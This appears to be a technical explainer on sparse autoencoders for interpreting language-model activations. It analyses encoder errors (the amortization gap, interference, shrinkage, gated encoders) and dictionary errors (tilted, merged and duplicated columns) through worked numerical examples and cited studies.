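# Encoder and decoder errors in sparse autoencoders and their effect on learned feature directions

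## What the encoder and decoder do, and what counts as an error in each

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activations of a larger one. When a language model processes text, each layer produces an activation vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The SAE rewrites that vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned collection. Researchers try to work out what each direction represents, such as Arabic script or the style of academic citations. They use these interpretations to explain the model's output, or to change its behaviour by strengthening or removing a direction.

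An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder determines which directions are present in the activation and how strongly. The decoder stores the directions and adds them up. Training adjusts both at once, and either can have errors.

### Activations as sparse sums of features

Individual neurons make poor units of explanation. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The explanation they favour is superposition: the network represents more properties than it has neurons, and it does so by giving each property its own direction, a particular combination of neurons. A property that a network represents in this way is a feature. The activation is then a sum,

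x = Dz

where x is the activation vector, each column d_i of the matrix D is the direction of one feature, and z lists how strongly each feature is present. D is the true dictionary and z the true code. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, set out the usual conditions. D has far more columns than x has entries. The columns have length 1 and are nearly perpendicular, meaning that the dot product of any two stays below a small bound. And only a few entries of z, at most some number k, differ from zero.

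A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, so the directions of more than n features can at best be nearly perpendicular. Because of the remaining overlap, a readout along one feature's direction also picks up any overlapping feature active on the same input. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) define this as interference in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. For example, let two features in a plane have directions d_1 = (1, 0) and d_2 = (0.5, 0.866), which are 60 degrees apart. An input that contains only the second feature, at strength 1, is x = (0.5, 0.866). Its dot product with d_1 is 0.5, so a naive readout gives the first feature a strength of 0.5 even though it is absent.

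Sparsity makes the overlap tolerable. If few features are active at once, interference is mostly small, and a nonlinear step such as a threshold can remove it. Compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, shows how much the nonlinear step helps. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, work through a case with a million features, of which 100 are active at a time. Constant factors aside, nonlinear recovery needs about 920 dimensions and linear recovery about 20,000, compared with the 4,096 dimensions of a typical transformer layer.

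Whether trained networks are really built from such features is unsettled. Bricken and colleagues take no position, and they allow that the "correct number of features" may not be a well-posed idea. But to speak of an SAE's errors, we have to assume that some true D and z exist. Researchers can measure these errors in synthetic experiments, where they choose D and z themselves, whereas in a language model D and z remain hypothetical.

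### The SAE equations

Write D' for the dictionary that the SAE learns and z' for the code it produces. The standard design computes

z' = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

x' = D'z' + b

where x' is the reconstruction. Each hidden unit of the SAE is a latent. Latent i has a row w_i in the encoder matrix W, which reads the activation, and a column d'_i in the decoder matrix D', which writes to the reconstruction. The vector b is a common offset, and c gives each latent its own threshold. ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero, so a latent is either silent or positively active. In Bricken and colleagues' experiments x had 512 entries, and the number of latents ranged from 512 to 131,072.

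Training minimizes a loss with two parts:

loss = ‖x − x'‖² + λ‖z'‖₁

The first part of the training loss is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of the latent activations multiplied by a constant λ that controls the strength of the penalty. Researchers want to keep L0, the average number of latents active per input, small. They penalize L1 instead because L0 is a count and provides no useful gradient for training.

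The substitution has a side effect called shrinkage, in which a latent is rightly active but fires too weakly. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a single latent whose activation is z'. Suppose that an activation of 1 would reconstruct the input perfectly. The loss is (1 − z')² + λz', which is minimized at z' = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 1, the optimal activation is 0.5, half the right strength.

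A TopK SAE computes W(x − b), keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. This enforces sparsity directly, so training needs only the reconstruction loss, and there is no pressure towards weak activations. But the limit of k active features is the same for every input, regardless of how many features the text involves. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, call TopK the most popular choice at present.

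The order of the latents is arbitrary in both designs. Swapping two latents, along with their encoder rows, decoder columns and thresholds, leaves every reconstruction the same. So does halving a latent's activations and doubling the length of its decoder column. This freedom of scale would ruin training under an L1 penalty because, as Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out, the SAE could reduce the penalty without changing its reconstructions by scaling activations down and columns up. The usual remedy is to hold every decoder column at length 1, which fixes the SAE's scale by convention. The true dictionary has the same ambiguity, since a feature at strength 2 along a unit vector is also a feature at strength 1 along a vector twice as long. If a design permits negative activations, the sign of each column is arbitrary too.

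Sparsity limits the ambiguity. Barin-Pacela and colleagues note that for any invertible matrix M, the dictionary DM with the code M⁻¹z yields exactly the same activation as D with z. Most choices of M would turn a code with ten active entries into one with thousands. Reordering and rescaling leave the number of active entries unchanged, so a limit on that number cannot distinguish dictionaries that differ only in those ways. Reordering doesn't change the L1 penalty either, but rescaling does, so the penalty requires columns of fixed length.

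### One pass or many: amortized and per-sample inference

The older way to find a code is sparse coding. It treats the dictionary as given and solves, for each input separately,

minimize over h: ½‖x − D'h‖² + λ‖h‖₁

Per-sample inference solves for each input's code separately. An SAE instead does amortized inference, using an encoder trained to predict the code in a single pass. The amortization gap is how much worse the encoder's code is than the best code under the same dictionary. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt prove in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) that, under superposition, a standard one-layer encoder cannot close this gap entirely.

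FISTA, the fast iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm, is the per-sample method that appears most often in this literature. It usually starts from a code of all zeros and repeats two steps. The gradient step compares the current reconstruction D'h with x and moves every entry of h in the direction that reduces the mismatch. The shrinkage step then pulls each entry towards zero by a fixed amount and sets any entry smaller in magnitude than that amount to zero. *Recklessly Approximate Sparse Coding* (2012) writes this step as sign(h)·max{0, |h| − λ/L}, where L is the largest eigenvalue of D'ᵀD' and 1/L is the step size. To match the non-negative codes of an SAE, *Sparse Coding with Multi-Layer Decoders using Variance Regularization* (2021) also sets negative entries to zero. FISTA is fast because it uses momentum, starting each new step a little beyond the current code in the direction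 of the last change. The problem is convex, so the starting point does not affect the result, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues put the usual number of iterations at 100 to 300.

Starting from zero, the first iteration of non-negative FISTA computes ReLU(D'ᵀx/L − λ/L), which is an SAE encoder whose rows are scaled copies of its decoder columns. Later iterations take account of what the other active latents already explain, which a single pass cannot do. When x contains only the second of the two features above and λ is close to zero, the first latent is at 0.33 after one step, a false activation due to the overlap. After the second step it is at 0.22, because the second latent now accounts for part of the same evidence, and it keeps falling towards zero in later steps.

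Per-sample inference depends only on x and the dictionary, so it is not affected by which combinations of features were common in the training data. It takes more compute than a one-pass encoder, which is one reason Bricken and colleagues chose an SAE to handle 8 billion activation vectors. They also worried that an iterative method might be "too strong" and recover features that the language model itself, with its simple layers, cannot access. On that view, a one-pass encoder is closer to what the network can use. This is a fair concern about interpretation, but it does not make the encoder's code a more accurate estimate of z. FISTA's activations are also biased somewhat low, because its objective contains the same L1 penalty.

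### Why an encoder row can differ from its decoder column

The encoder row w_i and the decoder column d'_i need not match, because they serve different purposes. The column must point along the feature so that adding it rebuilds the activation, while the row must respond to the feature and ignore everything else that might be present. Many older autoencoders still force the two to match, and the first FISTA step also uses the decoder columns as encoder rows.

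For the pair of features in the plane, the encoder rows must point in different directions from the decoder columns to separate the features exactly. If the first latent uses d_1 = (1, 0) as its encoder row, it responds with 0.5 to an input that contains only the second feature. A threshold of 0.5 would remove that response, but would also cut the latent's response to its own feature from 1 to 0.5. An exact row must have a dot product of 1 with d_1 and 0 with d_2. The only such vector in the plane is (1, −0.577), which is 30 degrees from the decoder column. The exact row for the second feature is (0, 1.155), also 30 degrees from its own column, so the rows are 120 degrees apart while the columns are 60 degrees apart.

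In general, for two features at an angle θ of 90° or less, the exact row lies 90° − θ from its column and has length 1/sin θ. Closely related features therefore need the most tilted and longest rows, and long rows amplify noise. At θ = 30°, the row has length 2 and doubles random noise in the activation. An encoder trained on noisy data will compromise between cancelling overlap and limiting noise. When features outnumber dimensions, no set of rows can cancel every overlap at once, so thresholds and sparsity have to deal with what remains.

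Trained SAEs show the tilt. Bricken and colleagues found three latents for different kinds of base64 strings (a way of writing binary data as text). Their decoder columns were very similar, while their encoder rows, though still similar, pointed further apart. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who replicated the work on another one-layer model, reports in a comment accompanying the paper that the median cosine similarity between a latent's row and its column was 0.5. He draws the same distinction between detecting a feature and representing it. In the two-feature picture, a cosine of 0.5 would mean that the two decoder columns were 30 degrees apart, but a real latent overlaps with many others, so the figure does not measure any single overlap. A wide angle between row and column is therefore not evidence of a fault by itself, and someone who wants a feature's direction should take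 it from the decoder.

### Encoder error, dictionary error and the residual

An encoder error is a difference between the encoder's output, z', and the correct code, z. A latent can fire when its feature is absent, fail to fire when its feature is present, or fire at the wrong strength. Rajamanoharan and colleagues similarly divide the encoder's work into detecting which features are active and estimating their magnitudes. Shrinkage is an error only in estimating magnitudes.

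A dictionary error, or decoder error, is a fault in the decoder's columns. A column may deviate from its feature's direction, merge two features into one, or duplicate another column. A feature may also have no column.

Encoder error compares z' with the true code z, whereas the amortization gap compares z' with the best code available under the learned dictionary D'. If D' is wrong, even a perfect solver, which has an amortization gap of zero, will return a code that differs from z.

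Both kinds of error end up in the reconstruction residual, the activation minus its reconstruction. Leave out the biases, and suppose that the latents stand in the same order as the features they match, at the same scale. Adding and subtracting Dz' gives

x − D'z' = Dz − D'z'

= (Dz − Dz') + (Dz' − D'z')

= D(z − z') + (D − D')z'

The first term is the encoder's contribution, a sum of the true feature directions, each weighted by the error in that feature's activation. The second is the dictionary's contribution, a sum of each column's displacement from its true direction, weighted by the activation of its latent.

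Suppose the first feature is present at strength 2 and the second is absent, so x = (2, 0). If the dictionary is perfect but the encoder returns (1.5, 0.2), the residual is 0.5·d_1 − 0.2·d_2 = (0.4, −0.173), because the first activation is too weak and the second is false. If the encoder instead returns the correct code (2, 0) but the dictionary's first column is tilted 10 degrees towards d_2, the residual is 2(d_1 − d'_1) = (0.03, −0.347). This residual would double if the feature were twice as strong. On inputs where the latent is inactive, even a large tilt causes no reconstruction error.

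The identity is exact, but its two terms cannot be recovered from the residual alone, because the residual is their sum and they can partly or wholly cancel. The residual's direction does not distinguish them either, since under superposition the true directions typically span the whole activation space, and any vector is some combination of them. The split is also partly a convention. D'(z − z') + (D − D')z is equally valid, and corresponding terms in the two versions differ by (D − D')(z − z'), which matters only when both errors are large. Finally, the identity applies only when the columns of D and D' are matched. If a feature has no learned column, the natural choice is to set its entry in z' to zero. Its whole contribution then falls in the first term and looks like a latent that failed to fire, although no encoder could have corrected the error.

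A small residual also doesn't guarantee that the encoder activated the correct latents. Nelson and colleagues prove that, for some dictionaries, given any encoder, there is another that reconstructs just as accurately but activates different latents on a non-negligible share of inputs. Classical theory rules this out when the dictionary has the restricted isometry property, which means that it roughly preserves the length of every sufficiently sparse code when mapping it to an activation. Two different sparse codes then cannot produce the same activation. Without some such condition on D, there may be no single correct code.

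### Measuring each error against a known truth

Because order and scale are arbitrary, any comparison between an SAE and the truth has to pair latents with features first and then use a score that ignores scale. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) does this for codes. Over a set of inputs, the researcher computes the Pearson correlation between every latent's activations and every true feature's activations. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for optimal assignment, then finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total. The score is the average over the pairs:

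MCC = (1/n) Σ |corr(z_i, z'_j)|, summed over the n matched pairs (i, j)

An MCC of 1 means that the codes are correct up to order and scale. Correlation ignores constant factors, so halving every activation doesn't lower the score. O'Neill and colleagues apply the formula to both codes and dictionary vectors, so a published MCC may refer to either. Here it always refers to codes.

Decoder cosine similarity compares the columns. After matching, it is the average of

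cos(d_i, d'_j) = d_i·d'_j / (‖d_i‖ ‖d'_j‖)

and it involves neither the encoder nor any test data. Researchers also compute it between two training runs of the same SAE when no true dictionary is available. It then measures whether the runs agree, and two runs can agree on a wrong direction.

Errors in either the encoder or the decoder can affect MCC. Barin-Pacela and colleagues describe two SAEs that could have the same MCC. The first has correct decoder columns but an encoder that activates the wrong latents, while the second has wrong columns and an encoder that compensates by routing information through correlated ones. Cosine similarity distinguishes the two because it is high for the first and low for the second. They also evaluate the encoder's choice of latents using support precision, the share of active latents whose features are present, and support recall, the share of present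 features whose latents are active. Both measures ignore activation strength, so a code with perfect precision and recall can still have every magnitude wrong.

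## Encoder errors when the dictionary is right

If training has found the true dictionary, then D' = D and the dictionary's term in the residual is zero, so any remaining error comes from the encoder. A standard one-layer encoder can still activate latents for absent features, miss features that are present and return the wrong strengths. Some of these errors occur because the encoder is a single linear map followed by a ReLU, and training cannot remove them. Others come from the L1 penalty.

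### Three features in a plane

Three features in two dimensions are enough to produce every kind of encoder error. Let their directions be unit vectors at 0, 120 and 240 degrees:

d_1 = (1, 0), d_2 = (−0.5, 0.866), d_3 = (−0.5, −0.866)

At most two features are active at once, and their strengths are never negative. Each pair of directions bounds a 120-degree sector, and the three sectors fill the plane. An activation inside a sector is a positive combination of the two directions at its edges and of no other pair, so every activation has exactly one correct code.

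Take the decoder columns as encoder rows and leave out the biases. The dot product of any two directions is −0.5, so the first latent's reading (its value before the ReLU) is z_1 − 0.5z_2 − 0.5z_3. Three inputs show what happens:

| Active features | Correct code | Readings | Code after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| First at strength 1 | (1, 0, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| First and second at strength 1 | (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
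| First at 2, second at 0.5 | (2, 0.5, 0) | (1.75, −0.5, −1.25) | (1.75, 0, 0) |

When only one feature is active, the encoder recovers its strength correctly. When two features are active at strength 1, each lowers the other's pre-activation, and both latents fire at half strength. If one feature is more than twice as strong as the other, the weaker one's pre-activation is negative and its latent doesn't fire.

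Biases do not solve the problem. Adding a bias of 0.5 to every reading would correct the pair at strength 1. But a single feature at strength 0.8 would then have a reading of 1.3, and the latents of the two absent features would each fire at 0.1.

No other encoder row removes the interference either. To read the first feature exactly, a row w needs w·d_1 = 1, w·d_2 = 0 and w·d_3 = 0. But d_2 and d_3 span the plane, so only the zero vector is perpendicular to both. Changing the row can shift interference from one feature to another but cannot reduce the total, because the three directions sum to zero and so w·d_2 + w·d_3 = −1 whenever w·d_1 = 1. For example, the row (1, 0.577) has no interference from the second feature, so it reads the first exactly when only those two are active. When only the first and third are active, it gives z_1 − z_3, which is zero if they are equally strong.

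A TopK encoder with k = 2 chooses its latents better. When two features are active in this example, they always have the two highest readings, even if one is negative. The strengths are still wrong because they come from the same readings.

A trained encoder's errors in feature strength depend on its training data. Suppose that half the training inputs contain one feature and half contain two, always at strength 1, and that the encoder rows are the decoder directions multiplied by a common factor s, which is all that training can change. The reconstruction loss is then the average of (s − 1)² and (s/2 − 1)², which is smallest at s = 1.2. The encoder therefore gives lone features a strength of 1.2 and paired features 0.6, both of which are wrong. If pairs were rarer, s would be closer to 1 and the paired strengths would be even further from their true value.

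FISTA, the per-sample method, avoids this error with the same dictionary. When the first two features are present at strength 1 and λ is close to zero, both of their latents reach 0.33 after one step and 0.56 after two. They eventually settle close to 1, with the third latent at zero. The amortization gap is the difference between FISTA's final code and the encoder's.

### The amortization gap theorem

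O'Neill and colleagues prove that the same obstacle exists for any number of features. Let there be N features in M dimensions, with at most K active at once. The theorem has four conditions:

- K is at least 2, and any combination of up to K features can occur at any strengths.
- M is smaller than N, so the features are in superposition.
- M is at least K log(N/K), roughly the number of dimensions that compressed sensing needs to recover the code.
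- The dictionary has the restricted isometry property.

The last two conditions ensure that a sufficiently good algorithm could recover the code, so any failure to recover it is due to the encoder. Under these conditions, an encoder made of one linear map and a ReLU must have a non-zero amortization gap.

The proof compares ranks. Ignoring biases, the encoder's readings for a code z are WDz. The matrix WD has a row and a column for every feature, but its rank is at most M because D maps the code into only M dimensions.

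When one feature is active alone at strength 1, the readings are the corresponding column of WD. For the code to be right after the ReLU, the active feature's own entry must be 1 and the others must be zero or negative. When the first two features are both active at strength 1, the first latent's reading is 1 plus the interference from the second feature, because the map is linear. This reading must also be 1, so the interference must be zero, since the ReLU removes negative interference only in latents whose features are absent. The same argument applies to every pair, so all the interference is zero and WD is the identity matrix, which has rank N. But WD has rank at most M, which is less than N, so this is a contradiction.

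In the three-feature example, WD has rows such as (1, −0.5, −0.5) and rank 2, so it cannot equal the identity, which has rank 3. If only one feature could be active at a time, the encoder would be exact despite the negative entries.

Adding biases does not fix these errors. When a feature is active alone with strength a, the encoder must output a for every value of a, so the bias must be zero. In synthetic experiments, O'Neill and colleagues found that adding biases made no statistically significant difference to the SAE's reconstruction, sparsity or recovery scores.

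Earlier results seem to point the other way. Arpit, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *On Optimality Conditions for Auto-Encoder Signal Recovery*, prove that a one-layer encoder can approximately recover sparse codes with high probability. Their encoder uses the true dictionary directions as its rows and computes

z'_i = ReLU(d_i·(x − mean of x) + mean of z_i)

The guarantee assumes that features occur independently, with non-negative and bounded strengths. It is strong when the directions have length 1 and are nearly perpendicular, and it gets stronger as the codes get sparser. The directions in the three-feature example overlap far too much to count as nearly perpendicular.

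O'Neill and colleagues point out that guarantees of this general kind claim much less than the theorem. Many assume that the encoder starts close to the true dictionary, or that codes come from a random distribution, so the encoder only has to succeed on most inputs. They also accept approximate codes, while the theorem is about exact recovery of every allowed code, so the two kinds of result are compatible. The rank argument applies only to a single pass, and an encoder with several layers or repeated steps can avoid this limit.

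Arpit and colleagues' approximate guarantee bounds the average absolute error over all latents. Most latents should be zero, so this average can be small even when the errors on the active ones are large. For example, if 10 of 1,000 features are active at strength 1 and the encoder returns those 10 at half strength and the rest at zero, the average error is only 0.005. The theorem, by contrast, proves that the encoder gets some inputs wrong, but doesn't show how many or by how much.

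### How large the gap is on synthetic data

O'Neill and colleagues measured the gap using data they generated from a known dictionary. Their basic setting has 16 features in 8 dimensions, with exactly 3 active on each input. They compared the standard SAE encoder with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which have at least one extra layer of hidden units between the activation and the code.

The three-feature example shows what an extra layer can do. The first feature's true strength is the largest of three numbers: zero, the reading from the row (1, 0.577) and the reading from the row (1, −0.577). The first of these rows is exact when the second feature is also active, and the other when the third is. No single row can make that choice, but one hidden layer can, for example by computing

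z_1 = ReLU(u·x + ReLU(v·x)), with u = (1, −0.577) and v = (0, 1.155)

When the first two features are active at strength 1, x = (0.5, 0.866), so u·x = 0 and v·x = 1, and the latent outputs 1. It also outputs 1 for the first feature alone, where u·x = 1 and v·x = 0. The outputs match because the second feature lowers u·x by 1 and the inner ReLU adds 1 back. When only the other two features are active at strength 1, u·x = −1 and v·x = 0, so the latent outputs 0.

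In the first experiment, the researchers trained each encoder to maximize the cosine similarity between its output and the true code, so the dictionary played no part. At convergence, an MLP with 1,024 hidden units had an MCC about 0.1 higher than the SAE encoder's. The gap remained even with direct supervision, which is strong evidence that the SAE encoder's form limits its performance.

MLPs of every width overtook the SAE's final score at about the same total compute. Their advantage was slightly larger in a bigger problem with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions, 20 of them active at once. It also held when some features were much more common and stronger than others. In that setting, the MLPs' MCC rose from about 0.6 to about 0.8, so the absolute score depends heavily on how the data are made.

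The second experiment fixed the decoder to the true dictionary and trained only the encoder, this time to reconstruct the activations. The MLPs again did better than the SAE encoder, with an MCC nearly 10% higher, and MLPs with 32 and 256 hidden units performed similarly. Per-sample optimization with the true dictionary, starting from the SAE's codes, did best.

The second comparison is less controlled than the first. According to the objectives O'Neill and colleagues state, the SAE and the MLPs minimized only reconstruction error, while the per-sample method also had an L1 penalty. Under superposition, several codes can reconstruct an activation equally well. In the three-feature example, adding the same amount to all three strengths leaves the reconstruction unchanged because the directions sum to zero. The L1 penalty favours the smallest of these codes, which gives the per-sample method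 information that the encoders did not have. The true strengths also came from a normal distribution, so about half were negative, and a ReLU latent cannot reproduce a negative strength. The per-sample method's objective does not exclude negative values, which may explain some of the method's lead.

The numbers also have limited application to real SAEs, because every input had the same number of active features, the features were uncorrelated, and the experiments did not include TopK encoders. The experiments still show that a correct dictionary does not guarantee a correct code. Replacing a trained SAE's encoder with a per-sample solver uses the same idea, but in that case the dictionary may be wrong too.

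### Explaining away

The rank argument applies when activations are noiseless and there are more features than dimensions. Noise creates a second obstacle, which can arise with only two features in two dimensions. *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) considers binary features, each present independently with its own probability. The activation is the sum of the present features' directions plus Gaussian noise. The noise makes certainty impossible, so the best an encoder can do is give the correct probability that each feature is present.

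They prove that a one-layer encoder cannot do this for overlapping features. More precisely, suppose a feature's direction is neither perpendicular nor parallel to that of at least one other feature. Then no choice of row w, bias c and function f ensures that, for every activation x, f(w·x + c) equals the probability that the feature is present. The result does not depend on the ReLU, because f can be any function.

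The reason is explaining away, a pattern of inference in which evidence for one cause makes another less likely. In Vafaii and colleagues' example, either rain or a sprinkler can wet the lawn, but only rain wets the roof. Rain and the sprinkler each have a prior probability of 10%. Rain adds 2 units of wetness to the lawn and 3 to the roof, while the sprinkler adds 2 to the lawn. The noise in each measurement has a standard deviation of 1.05.

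If the lawn measures 2 and the roof measures 1.5, halfway between the roof's dry and wet averages, rain and the sprinkler are equally likely, at 29% each. If the roof instead measures 3 and the lawn is unchanged, the probability of rain rises to 96% and that of the sprinkler falls to 3%. The roof measurement has no direct connection with the sprinkler and lowers its probability only because rain now accounts for the wet lawn.

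A single row could give the roof measurement a negative weight for the sprinkler. But the right weight varies with the input. For two features, the direction in which the log-odds of the first increase fastest is

d_1 + g(x)·d_2

when the noise has unit variance. Here g(x) is the probability of the second feature if the first is present, minus its probability if the first is absent. When the second feature is almost certainly present or almost certainly absent, g is close to zero and the best direction is d_1 itself. When its presence is in doubt, g is further from zero, and for features with a positive overlap the best direction tilts away from d_2. A one-layer encoder has to use the same direction for every input.

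Vafaii and colleagues searched numerically for the best encoder of this kind in the rain example. The sprinkler's decoder column points at 0 degrees, and a row perpendicular to the rain column, which would cancel rain entirely, would point at −34 degrees. The best row they found lies between the two, at −20 degrees. That angle reflects the compromise between cancelling overlap and limiting noise that tilts trained encoder rows away from their columns. The sprinkler probability it gives is too low when the roof is halfway wet (14% instead of 29%) and too high when the roof is wet (6% instead of 3%).

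Iterative inference does better because each latent's current estimate affects the others at the next step. Vafaii and colleagues' iterative procedure, which they also use to train dictionaries without an encoder, gives the sprinkler probabilities of 23% and 2%. Its average divergence from the correct probabilities is 0.0085 nats (a logarithmic unit of information), compared with 0.0216 for the best one-layer encoder. It is also inexact because it treats the features as independent once the activation is known, even though rain makes the sprinkler a less likely explanation for the same lawn. Their proof that it must outperform every one-layer encoder holds only if features are not too strong relative to the noise. For dictionary columns of equal length, a length below twice the noise's standard deviation is enough. With stronger features, the iterations may settle on the wrong explanation.

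The result applies to several common SAE designs besides the ReLU encoder, including JumpReLU and one version of BatchTopK. A JumpReLU latent outputs zero up to a threshold and its full reading above it. BatchTopK keeps the largest activations across a whole batch of inputs during training, and the result applies when it uses a fixed threshold afterwards. In all of these designs, each latent's output depends on a single projection of the activation. The result does not apply to an ordinary TopK SAE, because whether a latent fires there also depends on all the other readings. This limited form of competition can keep a latent from firing when others have higher readings, but it does not subtract the part of the activation that the other latents already account for.

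### Shrinkage and gated encoders

The L1 penalty would cause errors even if the encoder were replaced by a solver that found the lowest-loss code for each sample. The penalty shrinks a lone latent from 1 to 1 − λ/2, and the amount of shrinkage also depends on what else is active. When two features of the three-feature example are active at strength 1, their sum is a vector of length 1. If both latents fire at strength h, the loss is (1 − h)² + 2λh, which is smallest at h = 1 − λ. With λ = 0.2, a lone feature comes out at 0.9 and each feature in a pair at 0.8, so no single correction factor would correct both.

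Rajamanoharan and colleagues measure shrinkage in a trained SAE with a number γ, defined so that dividing every reconstruction by γ minimizes the squared error. An SAE with γ = 1 has no overall bias in scale, while γ below 1 means that its reconstructions are too small. They compute it as

γ = (average of ‖x'‖²) / (average of x'·x)

On the activations of a one-layer language model, standard SAEs had γ below 1, and it fell further as the researchers increased λ.

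γ is an average, so it can miss errors in individual activations. The encoder that returns 1.2 for lone features and 0.6 for paired ones has γ = 1, because the excess on half the inputs balances the shortfall on the other half. A value of 1 therefore rules out an overall bias but not errors due to interference.

The L1 penalty serves to keep latents silent, and it biases the strengths only because the same number has both jobs. Rajamanoharan and colleagues' gated SAE computes them separately:

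z' = 1[W_gate(x − b) + c_gate > 0] × ReLU(W_mag(x − b) + c_mag)

The first factor is the gate, which is 1 for each latent that may fire and 0 for the rest. The second factor sets how strongly each latent fires, and the two are multiplied elementwise. To save parameters, the matrices that compute the two factors share their row directions and differ only by a scale factor for each latent. This makes the encoder equivalent to one linear layer with a JumpReLU.

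A gate helps because its threshold does not reduce the latent's activation. For the earlier pair of features at 60 degrees, with the first feature's direction as its encoder row, an ordinary bias of −0.5 removes the false activation but halves the correct one. A gate that opens above 0.5 also removes the false activation, but leaves the correct one at 1. Other inputs still cause interference. The first latent fires at 1.5 if both features are active at strength 1, and also if the second feature is active alone at strength 3. This agrees with Vafaii and colleagues' result, which includes gated SAEs with shared directions.

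The gate's step from 0 to 1 has no useful gradient, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues apply the L1 penalty to the positive part of the gate's readings before the step. That penalty alone would push the gate towards always closing, so they add a third loss term that trains the same readings to reconstruct the activation through a copy of the decoder. The copy is frozen so that this term doesn't change the dictionary. The extra reconstruction increases the compute for each training step by up to 50%.

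Gated SAEs had γ close to 1 on both the one-layer model and Pythia-2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. In typical settings, they also needed about half as many active latents as standard SAEs for comparable reconstructions. Rajamanoharan and colleagues gave the standard SAEs 50% more latents in this comparison to equalize training compute.

"Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders" tested how much of the gated SAE's improvement over a standard SAE came from correcting shrinkage. The experiment froze the encoder and decoder directions of a trained standard SAE and learned only a new scale and shift for each latent's activation. This removed the shrinkage but achieved only a small part of that improvement. The paper concludes that most of the benefit comes from better encoder and decoder directions. If so, an L1 penalty on the activations also affects the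 dictionary that the SAE learns, in a way that rescaling the latents afterwards cannot repair.

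## Dictionary errors and the false codes they produce

If the dictionary is wrong but inference is perfect, the amortization gap is zero and any error in the code comes from the dictionary. Perfect inference here means that, for each activation x, the SAE gets the non-negative code z' that brings D'z' as close as possible to x. FISTA approaches this code when λ is close to zero.

### A column tilted by 20 degrees

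Take two features with perpendicular directions, d_1 = (1, 0) and d_2 = (0, 1). The SAE has the second column right, but its first column leans 20 degrees towards the second feature:

d'_1 = (cos 20°, sin 20°) = (0.940, 0.342), d'_2 = (0, 1)

When only the first feature is present, at strength 1, x = (1, 0). An exact reconstruction requires z'_1 = 1/0.940 = 1.064 to match the first coordinate. That activation also adds 1.064 × 0.342 = 0.364 to the second coordinate, which only a second activation of −0.364 could cancel. Activations cannot be negative, so the best code sets the second latent to zero and the first to 0.940, the dot product of x with the first column. The residual is (0.117, −0.321), with length 0.342.

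When both features are present at strength 1, x = (1, 1). The first latent again fires at 1.064 and adds 0.364 to the second coordinate. The second latent supplies the remaining 0.636 needed to bring that coordinate to 1, so the reconstruction is perfect.

| Active features | Correct code | Best code under D' | Residual length |
|---|---|---|---|
| First at strength 1 | (1, 0) | (0.940, 0) | 0.342 |
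| Second at strength 1 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| Both at strength 1 | (1, 1) | (1.064, 0.636) | 0 |
| First at 1, second at 0.3 | (1, 0.3) | (1.042, 0) | 0.060 |

The error in the first latent's dictionary column makes the second latent's encoder seem faulty, even though the second latent's own column is correct and inference is perfect. The second latent's activation is correct when its feature appears alone, too low when the first feature is also present, and zero when its feature is less than 0.364 times as strong as the first.

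The residual does not reveal the error either. It is zero on the third input, even though the code there is badly wrong, because the encoder's and dictionary's contributions cancel. The encoder contributes D(z − z') = (−0.064, 0.364), and the dictionary contributes (D − D')z' = (0.064, −0.364). The correct code, (1, 1), would leave a residual of length 0.347, so reconstruction loss penalizes an encoder that returns it.

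A tilt in the opposite direction causes false activations instead of missed ones. With d'_1 = (0.940, −0.342), an input that contains only the first feature gets the code (1.064, 0.364). The reconstruction is perfect, but the second latent fires even though its feature is absent.

In both cases, as long as the second latent fires, its error is tan θ times the strength of the first feature, where θ is the tilt. This factor is 0.087 at 5 degrees, 0.176 at 10 and 0.364 at 20, so the error is nearly proportional to the tilt. In *General Deviants*, Herman and Strohmer (2009) simulated per-sample sparse recovery with a perturbed dictionary and no noise, and found that the error in the code also grew linearly with the relative size of the perturbation.

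### Merged, duplicated and missing columns

A merged column represents two features. If it points halfway between d_1 and d_2, at (0.707, 0.707), and neither feature has its own column, then either feature alone activates the latent at 0.707 and leaves a residual of length 0.707. Both together activate it at 1.414 and leave no residual. The latent's activation therefore does not distinguish one feature from the other, or one strong feature from two weaker ones.

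In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) describe a likely case of merging in a 4,096-latent SAE trained on text embeddings from a Gemini model. One latent fires on mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and the Transformers franchise. They wrote this latent's column as a combination of columns from a 131,072-latent SAE, in which these topics activate separate latents. The larger SAE stands in for the true dictionary, so the example shows merging only relative to that SAE.

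When a dictionary has duplicate columns, the best code is not unique. If two columns both equal d_1, any two activations that add up to the feature's strength give the same reconstruction and the same L1 penalty. In a TopK SAE, a feature that activates both copies takes up two of the k places, which can exclude another feature that is present.

The activations of near-duplicate columns are sensitive to noise. Suppose two columns lie 10 degrees on either side of d_1. An input of (1, 0) activates both at 0.51, but (1, 0.05) activates them at 0.65 and 0.36. Once the second coordinate exceeds 0.176, only one of them is active. Someone looking at the inputs that activate each latent might see two distinct features when there is only one feature plus noise.

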